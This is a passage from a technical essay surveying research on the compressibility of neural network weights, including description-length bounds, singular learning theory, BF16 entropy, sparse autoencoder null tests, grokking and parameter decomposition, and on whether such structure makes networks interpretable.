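Qiu and colleagues tested the method on transformers with 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens of web text or image data. The requential code was 10 to 100 times shorter per token than the prequential code. The full requential code was shorter than a file storing the weights at 4 bits each, while the full prequential code was longer than the original 32-bit file. For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the requential code came to roughly 1 bit per weight.

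At that length, about 94% of a 16-bit file would be redundant. But the code describes the student, which learned from the teacher's text and predicts slightly less well than the teacher. Compressing an existing network this way would require training a student to imitate it and accepting the difference in loss. The receiver would also need enough computing power to repeat that training.

The result doesn't contradict the 2 to 3.5 bits per weight found in memorisation experiments, because the researchers in those experiments tried to fill their networks to capacity. Networks trained on 20 tokens per weight may be far from full. The requential code can't get shorter as training continues, even if the network forgets some of what it learned. It could therefore be much longer for a network trained on nearly 2,000 tokens per weight, but Qiu and colleagues don't report a figure for one.

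They also found that larger networks needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, even as the number of weights rose about a hundredfold. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, gave a similar result. The researchers trained up to eight networks of 77 million weights each on the same generated text, so a single code was enough to rebuild all of them. The more networks they averaged, the fewer bits it took to match the final loss of one network alone.

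This is stronger evidence than the earlier curvature measurements that large networks find simple solutions. But it doesn't quite establish the bolder claim, which is about networks trained on the same amount of data. A larger network reaches a given loss after less training, so its code has had less time to grow. If training continues to the end of the dataset, the larger network reaches a lower loss and may have absorbed more information. Larger networks also use more computation in decoding, and Qiu and colleagues think that smaller ones might compress further if they could use as much.

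The evidence is now better for the weaker claim, that complexity grows more slowly than size. When the researchers held training at 20 tokens per weight, the code length per weight fell steadily as models got larger, except among the smallest models. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues had found a similar trend with the prequential estimate, but the requential code is a valid description and gets below 4 bits per weight without extrapolation.

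Finzi and colleagues found that prequential estimates of epiplexity were typically several times larger than requential ones, though the two methods usually ranked datasets similarly. When they used the requential code to compare web text, chess games and small photographs, the text had the most structure and the photographs the least. The photographs contained the most information overall, but over 99% of it was random detail, such as exact pixel values.

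### Symmetries

Requential coding measures how much information went into training, but it doesn't identify what is redundant in the finished weights. Symmetries, such as being able to reorder hidden units, are the easiest redundancy to count. For a layer of n units, ignoring the order saves log₂(n!) bits. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP layer has 14,336 hidden units and about 176 million weights, so the saving is about 177,000 bits, or 0.001 bits per weight. Over all 32 layers, this saves 0.7 MB of a 16 GB file.

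Rotations save more, but still not much. Between layers, many language models adjust the running signal only by dividing it by its size and multiplying each entry by a fixed number. Engineers can merge the fixed numbers into the next layer's weights. Apart from rounding, rotating the whole signal then doesn't change the model's output, as long as every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. Llama's signal has 4,096 entries, so specifying a rotation takes 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 ≈ 8.4 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 17 megabytes, or about 0.1% of the file. Unlike reordering, rotation changes the last digits of the stored weights through rounding, so the rotated model doesn't match the original exactly.

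The valleys where only the product of two weights matters add about one free direction per hidden unit, or 459,000 in all. Together, these symmetries account for less than 0.02 bits per weight. Any large redundancy must come from flat directions that depend on what the network has learned.

### Counting flat directions

Statisticians have a classical estimate of how many bits are worth using to specify a model's weights. Suppose a sender uses the model to encode n data points. If a weight is off by a small amount δ, the loss on each point rises in proportion to δ², so the encoding of the whole dataset grows in proportion to nδ². An error of about 1/√n adds only a bit or so to that encoding, so greater precision is wasted. Specifying a weight to within 1/√n takes ½ log₂ n bits, so a model with d weights takes (d/2) log₂ n. If the data points are 10 trillion tokens, that is 21.6 bits per weight,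 which is more than the 16 bits per weight in a 16-bit file.

The estimate assumes that the loss rises in every direction and that no two settings of the weights compute the same function. Neither is true of neural networks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, by researchers at Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, replaces the estimate with one from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with equivalent weights. The theory considers the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume:

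V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. The value of λ near a particular set of trained weights is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. A low LLC means the volume shrinks slowly, so the sender can specify the weights less precisely.

The researchers construct a two-part code in which functions that take up more of this volume get shorter codewords. With ε in proportion to 1/n, the code exceeds the length of an ideal code, one that knows the true distribution of the data, by

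λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

The O(1) term stays bounded as n grows. If the network has no flat directions, λ is d/2 and m is 1, which gives the classical estimate. Flat directions reduce λ.

The researchers illustrate the effect with two-weight networks with λ equal to 1, 1/2 or 1/4. The loss formulas in this table produce those values. The bit counts are λ log₂(1/ε), ignoring constants.

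| Loss above the minimum | λ | Bits at ε = 1/256 | Bits at ε = 1/65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 4 | 8 |
| w₁² · w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 2 | 4 |

In the first row, both weights have to be within about 1/16 of zero to keep the loss below 1/256, so each takes 4 bits to specify. In the second row, w₂ has no effect, so only w₁ needs 4 bits. In the third, if w₂ is within 1/4 of zero, w₁ can take any value between −1 and 1, so w₂ needs only about 2 bits and w₁ needs none.

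Dividing the total among all d weights gives an estimate for quantization:

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

This comes from a less formal argument that compares the volume of one cell in the rounding grid with the volume of acceptable weights, but a cell with a small enough volume can still be the wrong shape. In the second row of the table, the formula gives each weight 2 bits, or a spacing of about 1/4. Rounding can then shift w₁ by 1/8, which raises the loss by 1/64, four times the tolerance. Ordinary rounding wastes 2 bits on w₂, so it needs more bits than the formula gives.

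### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, the researchers rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at several points in training. For each saved model, they found the fewest values each weight could be allowed to take while keeping the rise in loss below 0.5 nats per token. They then estimated the model's LLC by letting its weights drift randomly around their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss. A network with more flat directions should show a smaller rise.

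Copies with a higher LLC needed more allowed values. Over selected ranges of training, a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers left some copies out of the fits and excluded late copies because the original training seemed unstable. A cruder rounding method gave worse fits.

This supports the formula less than the close fit suggests. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of allowed values, but the researchers fitted a line to the number of values itself. Over a narrow range, both can look straight. The LLC also rose steadily during training in most of the models, and plotting the number of allowed values against training steps gave similar curves. Anything else that grows during training, such as the range of the weights, might fit about as well.

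The theory is also about very small tolerances, and ε = 0.5 is large. At this tolerance, log₂(1/ε) is only 1, so the omitted terms could easily matter more than the one in the formula. The researchers report similar curves at other tolerances.

The theorem behind the code assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces their true distribution exactly. The researchers call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. They suggest treating each block of text that fits in the model's input as one data point, which is reasonable for training loss but not for what a model can do over long conversations.

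The biggest obstacle to calculating a minimum is the LLC estimates. They depend on the settings of the random drift, and they were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, values the researchers call unrealistic. Taken literally, an LLC of 500 at this tolerance would mean that about 500 bits, or 63 bytes, could describe a 6.9-billion-weight language model. λ would have to be about 370 million for the code to use even 2 bits per weight on an 8-billion-weight network trained on 10 trillion tokens.

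## Which regularities show that weights are not random

Random numbers can have regularities. A list of totals from throwing two dice, for example, is compressible because 7 comes up six times as often as 2. This is a problem for the argument that people can understand compressible networks, which starts from the idea that a regularity in the weights shows they aren't random. To show that a regularity comes from training, researchers have to compare the weights with a null model, a set of numbers that resembles the weights in some way but comes from a process without learning.

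### Lossless compression

Most large language models store their weights in a 16-bit format called BF16. One bit gives the sign. Eight bits give the exponent, which sets the power of two, and the other seven give the mantissa, which places the number between that power of two and the next:

value = (−1)^sign · 2^(exponent − 127) · (1 + mantissa/128)

For example, a weight of −0.15625 has a sign bit of 1, an exponent of 124 and a mantissa of 32, which gives −1 × 1/8 × 1.25.

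Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured the entropy of the sign, exponent and mantissa of the weights in recent language models. The sign and mantissa were close to their maximum of 1 and 7 bits, so compressing them would save almost nothing. The exponent had an entropy of about 2.6 bits out of 8, and only around 40 of its 256 possible values occurred. The researchers' format, DFloat11, gives common exponents short codes and leaves the other bits unchanged. It shrank an 8-billion-weight model from 16.06 GB to 11.23 GB, and the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 from 812 GB to 551 GB, without changing the value of any weight.

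*ZIPSERV* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar exponent entropies of 2.57 to 2.74 bits in three other models. The seven most common exponents covered over 95% of the weights.

A 128-billion-bit file that can be compressed by about a third was not generated by coin flips. But coin flips are a very weak null model for weights. If coin flips had set every exponent bit, a quarter of the weights would have magnitudes above 10^19.

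A better null model is Gaussian noise, meaning independent random numbers that follow a bell curve. *LCT* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates the entropy of such noise in BF16 format. The exponent has 2.545 bits of entropy and the full 16-bit number has 10.464, so an ideal code would make a file of this noise 35% smaller.

| Numbers stored in BF16 | Exponent entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 8 |
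| Gaussian noise | 2.545 |
| Nemotron-H-8B, six groups of weights (Zhu and colleagues) | 2.58–2.70 |
| Three language models (Fan and colleagues) | 2.57–2.74 |

Zhu and colleagues also ran the DFloat11 software on a file of Gaussian noise, which shrank by 33%. The two trained models shrank by 30% and 32%, so trained weights are slightly harder to compress in this way than noise.

The saving arises because each exponent in the format covers a range twice as wide as the one below it. If the standard deviation of the weights is 1, then 27% of them have a magnitude between 1 and 2, 30% between 1/2 and 1, and 19% between 1/4 and 1/2. Below 1/4, each exponent covers about half as many weights as the one above it, and almost no weights have a magnitude above 4. The seven most common exponents should cover about 97.5% of the weights. Fan and colleagues found that the best run of seven neighbouring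 exponents covered 97.1% on average, across 3,875 matrices from four families of models.

Their proof requires only that the weights follow a bell curve. It uses no facts about language or training, although they call the pattern an intrinsic property of language models. Multiplying all the weights by a constant mostly just shifts the exponents, so the saving doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. A network that starts from Gaussian random weights is about as compressible before training as after it.

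The small gap between noise and real weights could come from training. In Nemotron, extreme weights are more common than a bell curve predicts, which raises the entropy. But combining matrices with different spreads has the same effect, even if each matrix is just noise.

### The shuffling test

Randomly shuffling the entries of a trained matrix doesn't change how often each exponent occurs, so a code based on those frequencies still produces a file of the same size. But the network no longer works, because each unit now receives the wrong weights for its inputs.

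In a similar experiment, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights in each matrix of Pythia models with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). The resulting networks had very high loss, although this kind of noise compresses about as well as trained weights do.

The frequencies leave out nearly all the information in the matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. Even if a receiver knows how often every value occurs, the sender needs about 10.5 bits per entry, or 176 million bits in total, to specify where the values go. Rounding experiments show that many of those bits make no difference to predictions, but the arrangement contains everything the network has learned about which inputs go together.

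Shuffling is therefore a simple test for other regularities. A pattern that survives it can't explain how the network works. One that disappears depends on how the weights are arranged, though it may still play no part in the network's predictions.

### Singular values

One way to look for structure in the arrangement is to split a matrix into simple patterns:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern responds to one direction in the input, v, and produces one direction in the output, u. The singular value s is the strength of the connection. Random matrix theory predicts what these strengths look like when the entries are independent noise. For a large matrix with m rows, n columns and a standard deviation of σ, where m is at least n, nearly all the singular values lie between

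σ(√m − √n) and σ(√m + √n)

An MLP matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns. If its entries were noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, its singular values would run from about 1.1 to 3.7. If training then added a simple pattern that raised or lowered every weight by 0.002, a tenth of the noise, the variance of the weights would rise by only 1%, which would hardly change the compression software's result. But the pattern adds up across the matrix and would produce a singular value of about 15, far outside the range for noise, which shuffling the entries would remove.

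Matthias Thamm, Max Staats and Bernd Rosenow made this comparison for trained networks in 2022. Most of the singular values and their singular vectors matched the predictions for random matrices. Only the vectors for the largest singular values clearly differed from those predictions. This seemed to suggest that a few strong patterns contain what a network has learned and the rest is left over from the random starting weights.

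In *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), the same three researchers found that this picture is incomplete for transformers. The smallest singular values also departed from the predictions, and their directions overlapped with important directions in the network's signals. Setting the values that departed from the predictions to zero, whether large or small, raised perplexity much more than removing values from the middle of the range. After fine-tuning on a specific task, the smallest tenth of the singular values could be the third most influential tenth.

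A small singular value can matter because its effect also depends on the strength of the input. A singular value of 0.5 with an input of 100 contributes 50 to the output, while a singular value of 2 with an input of 1 contributes only 2. So compressing a matrix by deleting its smallest singular values may remove something important, even though it changes the weights as little as possible.

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney have argued more specifically that the large singular values of well-trained networks follow a power law whose exponent indicates how good the training was. Thamm and colleagues found that a power law did not generally describe the large values in the networks they studied. The large values can still differ from what noise would produce, even if researchers disagree about whether they follow a power law.

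Weights can store information even when their statistics match the predictions for noise. For example, a matrix of the same size could store a million random associations, each linking an input of 4,096 plus and minus ones to an output of 14,336 plus and minus ones. The matrix is the sum of the million products yxᵀ, where x is an input and y is its output. Its entries follow a bell curve, and its singular values fall close to the range for noise. But when the matrix is applied to a stored input and the result is compared with a list of the million outputs, the correct output's match score is over seven standard deviations above the average. Picking one item from a million takes about 20 bits, so the matrix holds about 20 million bits that look like noise to anyone without the inputs and the list.

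### Directions shared between networks

Comparing many networks can reveal regularities that aren't visible in a single one. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that networks with the same design tend to use the same few directions in each layer, even when they learned different tasks from different starting weights.

The researchers gathered over 1,200 models, most of them public. For each layer, they stacked the matrices from all the models, subtracted an average and found the directions that accounted for most of the variation. They then projected a network's weights onto those directions, discarding everything else, and measured how well the network still worked.

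About 500 of the models were vision transformers, which classify images. The researchers found a 16-dimensional subspace for these and projected onto it five further models that they hadn't used to find it. The five models' average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%. A layer in a standard vision transformer handles signals with 768 entries, so a random 16-dimensional subspace would keep only about 2% of the squared size of the weights, and luck therefore can't explain the result.

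Models might share directions in their weights because they were trained from the same original model. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a specific task. The fine-tuned copies all remain close to the original. If fine-tuning changes the weights by 1% of their overall length, for instance, about 99.99% of the squared length still comes from the original weights. Such copies share directions even if the changes from training on different tasks have nothing in common.

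Much of the collection was trained from shared starting networks. The 50 Llama models are fine-tuned versions of the same 8-billion-weight network. Another 500 items are LoRA adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices that adjust a fixed network, Mistral 7B. The adapters don't include Mistral's original weights, but they were all trained to adjust the same network. For complete models, subtracting an average doesn't always remove the shared starting weights. When the method analyses only one side of a matrix, it subtracts an average row or column, which leaves most of those weights in place.

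Networks trained separately from scratch provide a better test. Kaushik and colleagues analysed nine ResNet-50 image networks, each trained on a different dataset. Projecting the weights onto a shared subspace reduced average accuracy from 81.0% to 77.9% on tasks that were not used to find the subspace. They also rebuilt each of 20 image generators from directions found in the other 19, and the rebuilt generators produced pictures of similar quality. These results suggest some shared structure, but both samples are small, and both scored low on the researchers' own measure of whether a collection of networks is suitable for this analysis.

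The size of the subspace also matters, because a subspace with nearly as many dimensions as the layer would preserve any network, shared structure or not. As one check, the researchers rebuilt the adapters from the directions they had left out, which worked far worse. This shows that the leading directions matter, but not that they are universal, since leading directions always hold more of the variation than the rest. Directions taken from shuffled matrices, or from unrelated networks of the same design, would be a more demanding comparison.

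Kaushik and colleagues prove that if tasks share a small set of directions, researchers can estimate those directions from enough well-trained models, with an error that falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks. They state that they do not prove such a set exists, so the theory doesn't settle the question.

If shared directions exist, each additional network could need only a very short description. For new image tasks, the researchers kept the shared directions fixed and trained only about 10,000 coefficients instead of 86 million weights. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.1% on CIFAR-100, but from 98.8% to 90.1% on a set of flower photographs. At 16 bits each, the coefficients would take 20 kilobytes, but they describe the network only to a receiver who already has the shared directions. The saving is therefore little evidence of how long the description would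 be for a receiver who starts with nothing.

### Algorithmic complexity during training

Eduardo Sakabe and colleagues looked for regularities that simple frequency counts would miss, in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025). They studied networks in which each weight has only two possible values, so a matrix is a grid of ones and zeros. They estimated its algorithmic complexity with the block decomposition method, which cuts the grid into small blocks and adds up

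Σ (K_i + log₂ n_i)

for each distinct block i. K_i is an estimate of the block's Kolmogorov complexity, which comes from running huge numbers of tiny programs and recording how often each block appears as output. The number of times the block occurs in the grid is n_i. A block that occurs 1,000 times therefore costs only about 10 bits more than one that occurs once.

The researchers tracked both this quantity and entropy during training. This quantity correlated more strongly with the training loss than entropy did, across several network sizes and repeated runs with different random choices. They interpret this as evidence that learning is a form of compression, in which the weights become simpler as the network improves.

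The method detects arrangement within a block. A 4-by-4 chessboard pattern gets a low score, while a scrambled block with the same number of ones usually gets a higher one. But the sum of the scores doesn't record where each block belongs in the grid. Shuffling whole blocks breaks the network but leaves the sum unchanged, so the shuffling argument applies to blocks too. For the same reason, the sum isn't the length of a file from which a receiver could rebuild the weights.

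Reordering hidden units causes the opposite problem, because the function stays the same but the blocks and their total complexity can change. The correlation with loss is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as with the LLC, any quantity that changes steadily during training would correlate with it. Shuffling a copy of each matrix at each stage of training would provide a useful null model. If the complexity of the real matrices fell further than that of the shuffled copies, the arrangement within blocks would be getting simpler. Even then, results from binary networks might not carry over to 16-bit ones.

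### Interpretability tools on random networks

Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for finding meaningful patterns in a network's activations, the signals that pass between its layers. They don't analyse the weights directly. Researchers use them because they suspect that networks represent more features than a layer has units, by giving the features overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it works if only a few features are active at once.

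A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate those features. It turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, called latents, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = TopK(Ex + b), x̂ = Dz

E and D are matrices, b is a list of constants, and TopK sets all but the k largest latents to zero. Training adjusts E, D and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Heap and colleagues mostly used 64 times as many latents as the activation has entries and allowed 32 to be active at a time. For an activation with 4,096 entries, that is about 262,000 latents.

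The test of whether a latent has a meaning used a language model, which read examples of text on which the latent was active and wrote an explanation. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether tokens in other examples had been marked correctly. A score of 0.5 means the explanation is no better than guessing, and 1 means it perfectly separates correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones.

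They trained these autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on three randomised versions: the network before training, one with every matrix replaced by matching Gaussian noise, and one with everything replaced except the embeddings. As a further control, they fed the trained network fresh noise in place of each token, so the same word never produced the same input twice.

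In the largest model, explanations for the randomised networks scored about as well as those for the trained one, while the noise-input control scored close to chance. Across the models, the autoencoders also reconstructed activations about as accurately for random networks as for trained ones. So a high explanation score doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

The likely reason is that the text has structure, which random weights can pass on. Suppose an activation combines a few active features f according to x = Af. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WA)f, in which the same features are active but have new directions. An autoencoder can still find them. In toy experiments, the researchers also found that a random network can make its inputs look sparser than they were. They don't know which effect explains more of the result.

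Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones by one measure, how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In random networks, latents in both early and late layers tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. A latent that responds to mentions of debt in many different words is more likely to depend on trained weights than one that responds only to the word "bank", which is easy to explain but can arise without training.

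Earlier comparisons had favoured trained networks more clearly. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers. This is compatible with the later result, because the gap in Pythia was also larger in the smaller models. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language may be unusual because rare words already correspond to rare ideas, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether these autoencoders beat random baselines.

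Heap and colleagues claim only that average explanation scores can't establish that autoencoders have found learned features in trained networks. This evidence doesn't show that autoencoders fail to find such features.

### Patterns that carry the function

A working network's performance is enough to show that its weights aren't random, without a compression test. Llama 3 8B, for example, scores 65.5% on MMLU, where guessing would be expected to score 25%. It is more useful to find which patterns in the weights produce that score.

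Removing a pattern tests whether a network depends on it, and discarding everything else tests whether the pattern is enough by itself. Removal experiments on singular values show that some patterns at both ends of the range matter more than those in the middle. When weights are projected onto shared directions, those directions are nearly enough to preserve accuracy in some image networks. The frequencies of the exponents are not enough at all, because shuffling a matrix preserves them but leaves it useless.

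Deleting any large part of a network may break it, so in both tests researchers should compare the damage with the damage from deleting a random part of the same size. They should also check more than one task, because a network can lose particular abilities with little change in its average loss.

A pattern can pass both tests without helping anyone understand what the network computes. For example, one direction in a matrix may be essential to the network even if the 4,096 numbers that describe it mean nothing to a reader. Methods such as parameter decomposition therefore try to split the weights into parts that each perform a recognisable computation.

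## The case that structure in weights makes them understandable

People who search weights for recognisable computations assume that the weights contain them. The LessWrong user 1a3orn defends that assumption in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, arguing that "inscrutable" describes what people know about the matrices, not the matrices themselves. 1a3orn imagines an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's huge tables of observations and decides that movements in the sky are inscrutable. Johannes Kepler later used those tables to find his laws of planetary motion.

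1a3orn also argues that the difficulty of interpreting a network comes mainly from what it has learned. A model trained on everything people write has to represent an enormous range of things, so any other kind of model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would probably be hard to interpret too. The known alternatives look even harder to interpret. In a brain, for example, neurons fire at irregular times and measuring the strength of a single connection can be a major task, whereas anyone with a neural network's file can read every weight.

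The essay points to some early successes. Researchers had found units that respond to ideas as abstract as Catholicism, edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and steered a maze-solving network by changing one of its internal signals.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, similarly see the main obstacle as complexity rather than opacity, because researchers can record every weight and activation throughout training. But the theory they expect would mostly describe overall statistics, as physics does for a gas. They leave individual computations to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology.

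The comparison with Kepler works only if there is a short law to find. Kepler could replace thousands of observations with three laws because planets move in a simple way. If a language model is hard to understand because of its domain, explaining the whole model could take as much work as explaining all the knowledge it contains. A list of birthdays, for example, is easy to understand, but no summary can replace it. 1a3orn accepts that researchers have not explained the vast majority of weights in large models, and that the lack of an easier alternative doesn't make the matrices easier to read. The essay makes a good case that weights are understandable in principle, but gives little idea of how much work understanding them would take.

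### Short descriptions and shared codes

Some interpretability researchers expect networks to have compressed, modular descriptions that are easier to check. A modular description consists of parts that do separate jobs and interact in only a few places. Suppose a system has ten parts that work independently, each with 1,000 possible inputs. An inspector can check the parts one at a time with 10,000 tests, while testing every combination would take 10^30. Checking parts separately matters most for dangerous behaviour that only a rare input would trigger, because ordinary testing is unlikely to find it.

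These researchers have some reasons to expect modularity. Much of the world divides into separate regularities, and people already have concepts for many of them. Training also improves a network in small steps, which favours parts that are useful by themselves over parts that work only once the other parts are in place.

A description can be short and still hard to read. Web developers often "minify" their programs, which removes the comments and shortens the names to single letters. The minified program works the same way and has fewer characters, but it is much harder to follow.

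Weights may also be understandable because training changes all of a network's parts at once. If one part changed the form of its output, it would disrupt every part that uses that output. Training should therefore favour a common internal code that many parts can use, and people may be able to learn that code too. Language models provide some evidence for this, as the layers that supply a fact seem to represent the answer with the same vectors that the network uses for input tokens.

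These two arguments are in tension. One is that networks are understandable because they have short descriptions, and the other is that they are understandable because training favors a widely readable code even when a shorter one is available.

The four-letter alphabet from earlier, which takes 1.75 bits per letter with a fitted code and 2 with a fixed-length one, shows the trade-off. If another part of the network sent the same letters with their frequencies reversed, the fitted code would use 2.625 bits per letter there. Each sender could get down to 1.75 bits with a private code, but then every reader would need a separate table for every sender. With many readers, those tables could take up more space than the private codes save, and a shared code, such as the fixed-length one, would give the shorter description. With few readers, the shortest description would use private codes, which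 are harder for an outsider to learn.

So compressing a network could make it either easier or harder to understand, and the comparison of narrow and wide image networks by Casper and colleagues doesn't show which.

### A network that learned to add

Modular addition is the best example of a task where a network's weights have both a short description and an explanation people can understand. It means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the fixed number is 113, for example, 70 plus 60 is 130, which leaves 17.

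Small networks often learn this task in two stages. A network first memorises its training examples, reaching perfect accuracy on them after a few hundred steps while still failing on new pairs. Much later, in some runs after about 100,000 steps, it suddenly starts to answer new pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that one such network had learned. The network turns each number into an angle, so that counting from 0 to 113 goes round a circle a whole number of times, k. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Full turns make no difference to an angle, so this also takes the remainder. The network combines the angles with a standard rule from trigonometry:

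cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113

It uses this and the matching rule for sines to give each possible answer c a score. Leaving out constants, the score is

score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over several values of k

The correct answer makes the angle zero or a whole number of turns, so each cosine reaches its maximum of 1. With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one would still get 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. With k = 52, the same wrong answer gets −0.97. Adding the cosines for a few frequencies gives the correct answer a clearly higher total than the others, and the network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five frequencies.

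DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how much such networks could be compressed at each point in training. They trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. For addition, they trained on 20% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

To compress a network, the researchers kept only the strongest patterns in each matrix, as measured by its singular values, and rounded the remaining numbers. If this changed the training loss by less than a set tolerance, they compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. They searched for the combination of patterns and rounding that gave the smallest file.

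The compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they began to generalise. Networks trained without a complexity penalty stayed large and never generalised. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) describes earlier work that found a similar compression during grokking using a different measure, one that extends the method of counting the regions of input space where a network behaves linearly.

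The results depended heavily on the compression method. DeMoss and colleagues report that the compressed size of the raw weights stays roughly flat throughout training, because the file is mostly random detail left over from the starting weights and the training process. Rounding alone gave files about twice as large as the full method's, and it did not show the rise and fall for addition and subtraction when ordinary weight decay was the only penalty.

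The main results came from networks trained with an extra penalty that encourages matrices to have only a few strong patterns. The compression method exploits this property, so the penalty may have caused some of the fall in file size. It can't explain all of the fall, because the penalty also applied while the files were growing.

The main measurements also used a loose tolerance of 1. If the loss is in nats, an increase of 1 would cut the probability of a correct answer from nearly 1 to about 0.37. But the rise and fall appeared at other tolerances too.

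The compressed networks were still far from minimal. The one-layer networks have about 226,000 weights, or 0.9 megabytes at 32 bits per weight. DeMoss and colleagues report files 30 to 40 times smaller than simpler methods give, which suggests a size of roughly 25 kilobytes. A plain list of the training answers for addition would take about 2 kilobytes. By the earlier formula, a useful guarantee of accuracy on new pairs would need a description of less than 1 kilobyte, and none of their files was that small.

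Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by noticing waves in the weights and working out what the network did with them; the compressed file did not reveal it. The shortest description of the finished function is a line of code that adds two numbers and takes the remainder, without the trigonometry the network uses. The network became explainable and more compressible at the same time because it had switched from many separate answers to one rule. Modular addition has such a rule by design, so this is weak evidence about networks that learn from ordinary text.

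### Splitting weights into parts

Parameter decomposition tries to find short descriptions that people can read. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes a network's full list of weights as a sum of lists called components:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

It defines the network's mechanisms as the set of components that gives the shortest description, on average, of the network's behaviour on each training data point. A good set therefore contains simple components, and the network needs only a few of them at a time.

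Each component in this method has as many numbers as the network has weights, so splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 components would take 280 billion numbers. A successor from later in 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition, avoids this by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of matrices of the form uvᵀ, as the singular value decomposition does. Here, though, the pieces don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that overlap in superposition.

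In tests on toy networks with known mechanisms, these methods recovered the ones that were spread over several units or that worked on overlapping features. In a small transformer trained on a toy task, they also found induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They decomposed about 28 million of those weights, covering every matrix except the embeddings.

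Their method trains a second network to give each pattern an importance g between 0 and 1 for every token. A pattern with an importance of 0 should be removable without changing the prediction. To test this, the method multiplies each pattern by a number m between g and 1 and measures the change in the output:

W′ = Σ m_c · u_c v_cᵀ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

A pattern with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while a pattern with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. Training adjusts the patterns and importances to keep the output stable while minimizing the total importance.

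If the test only ever removed all the unneeded patterns together, the method could easily pass it by creating a separate pattern for each training example, tuned to give the right output when every other pattern is off. These patterns would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Leaving some of the unneeded patterns on exposes this, because their effects add up and spoil the output. Bushnaq and colleagues choose some combinations of patterns to leave on at random and search for others that do as much damage as possible.

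A penalty also discourages patterns that combine unrelated jobs. For a pattern that is fully important on n tokens, it is roughly n · log₂(1 + n). A pattern used on 1,000 tokens therefore has a penalty of about 9,970. Splitting it into two patterns, each used on 500 tokens, reduces the total to about 8,970.

The finished decomposition contained about 10,000 active patterns, and the network needed an average of 205 of them on any one token. This table shows how well the language model predicted text with different sets of patterns switched on. The last column gives the fraction of the original training that produces an equally good network.

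| Patterns in use | Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All patterns | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded patterns reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only patterns with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only patterns with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the needed patterns raises the loss by 0.23 nats, or about 0.33 bits, per token. That is slightly more than the increase from Balın's 2-bit rounding of a much larger model, measured on web text. The loss is lower when the unneeded patterns stay partly on, so even these contribute to predictions.

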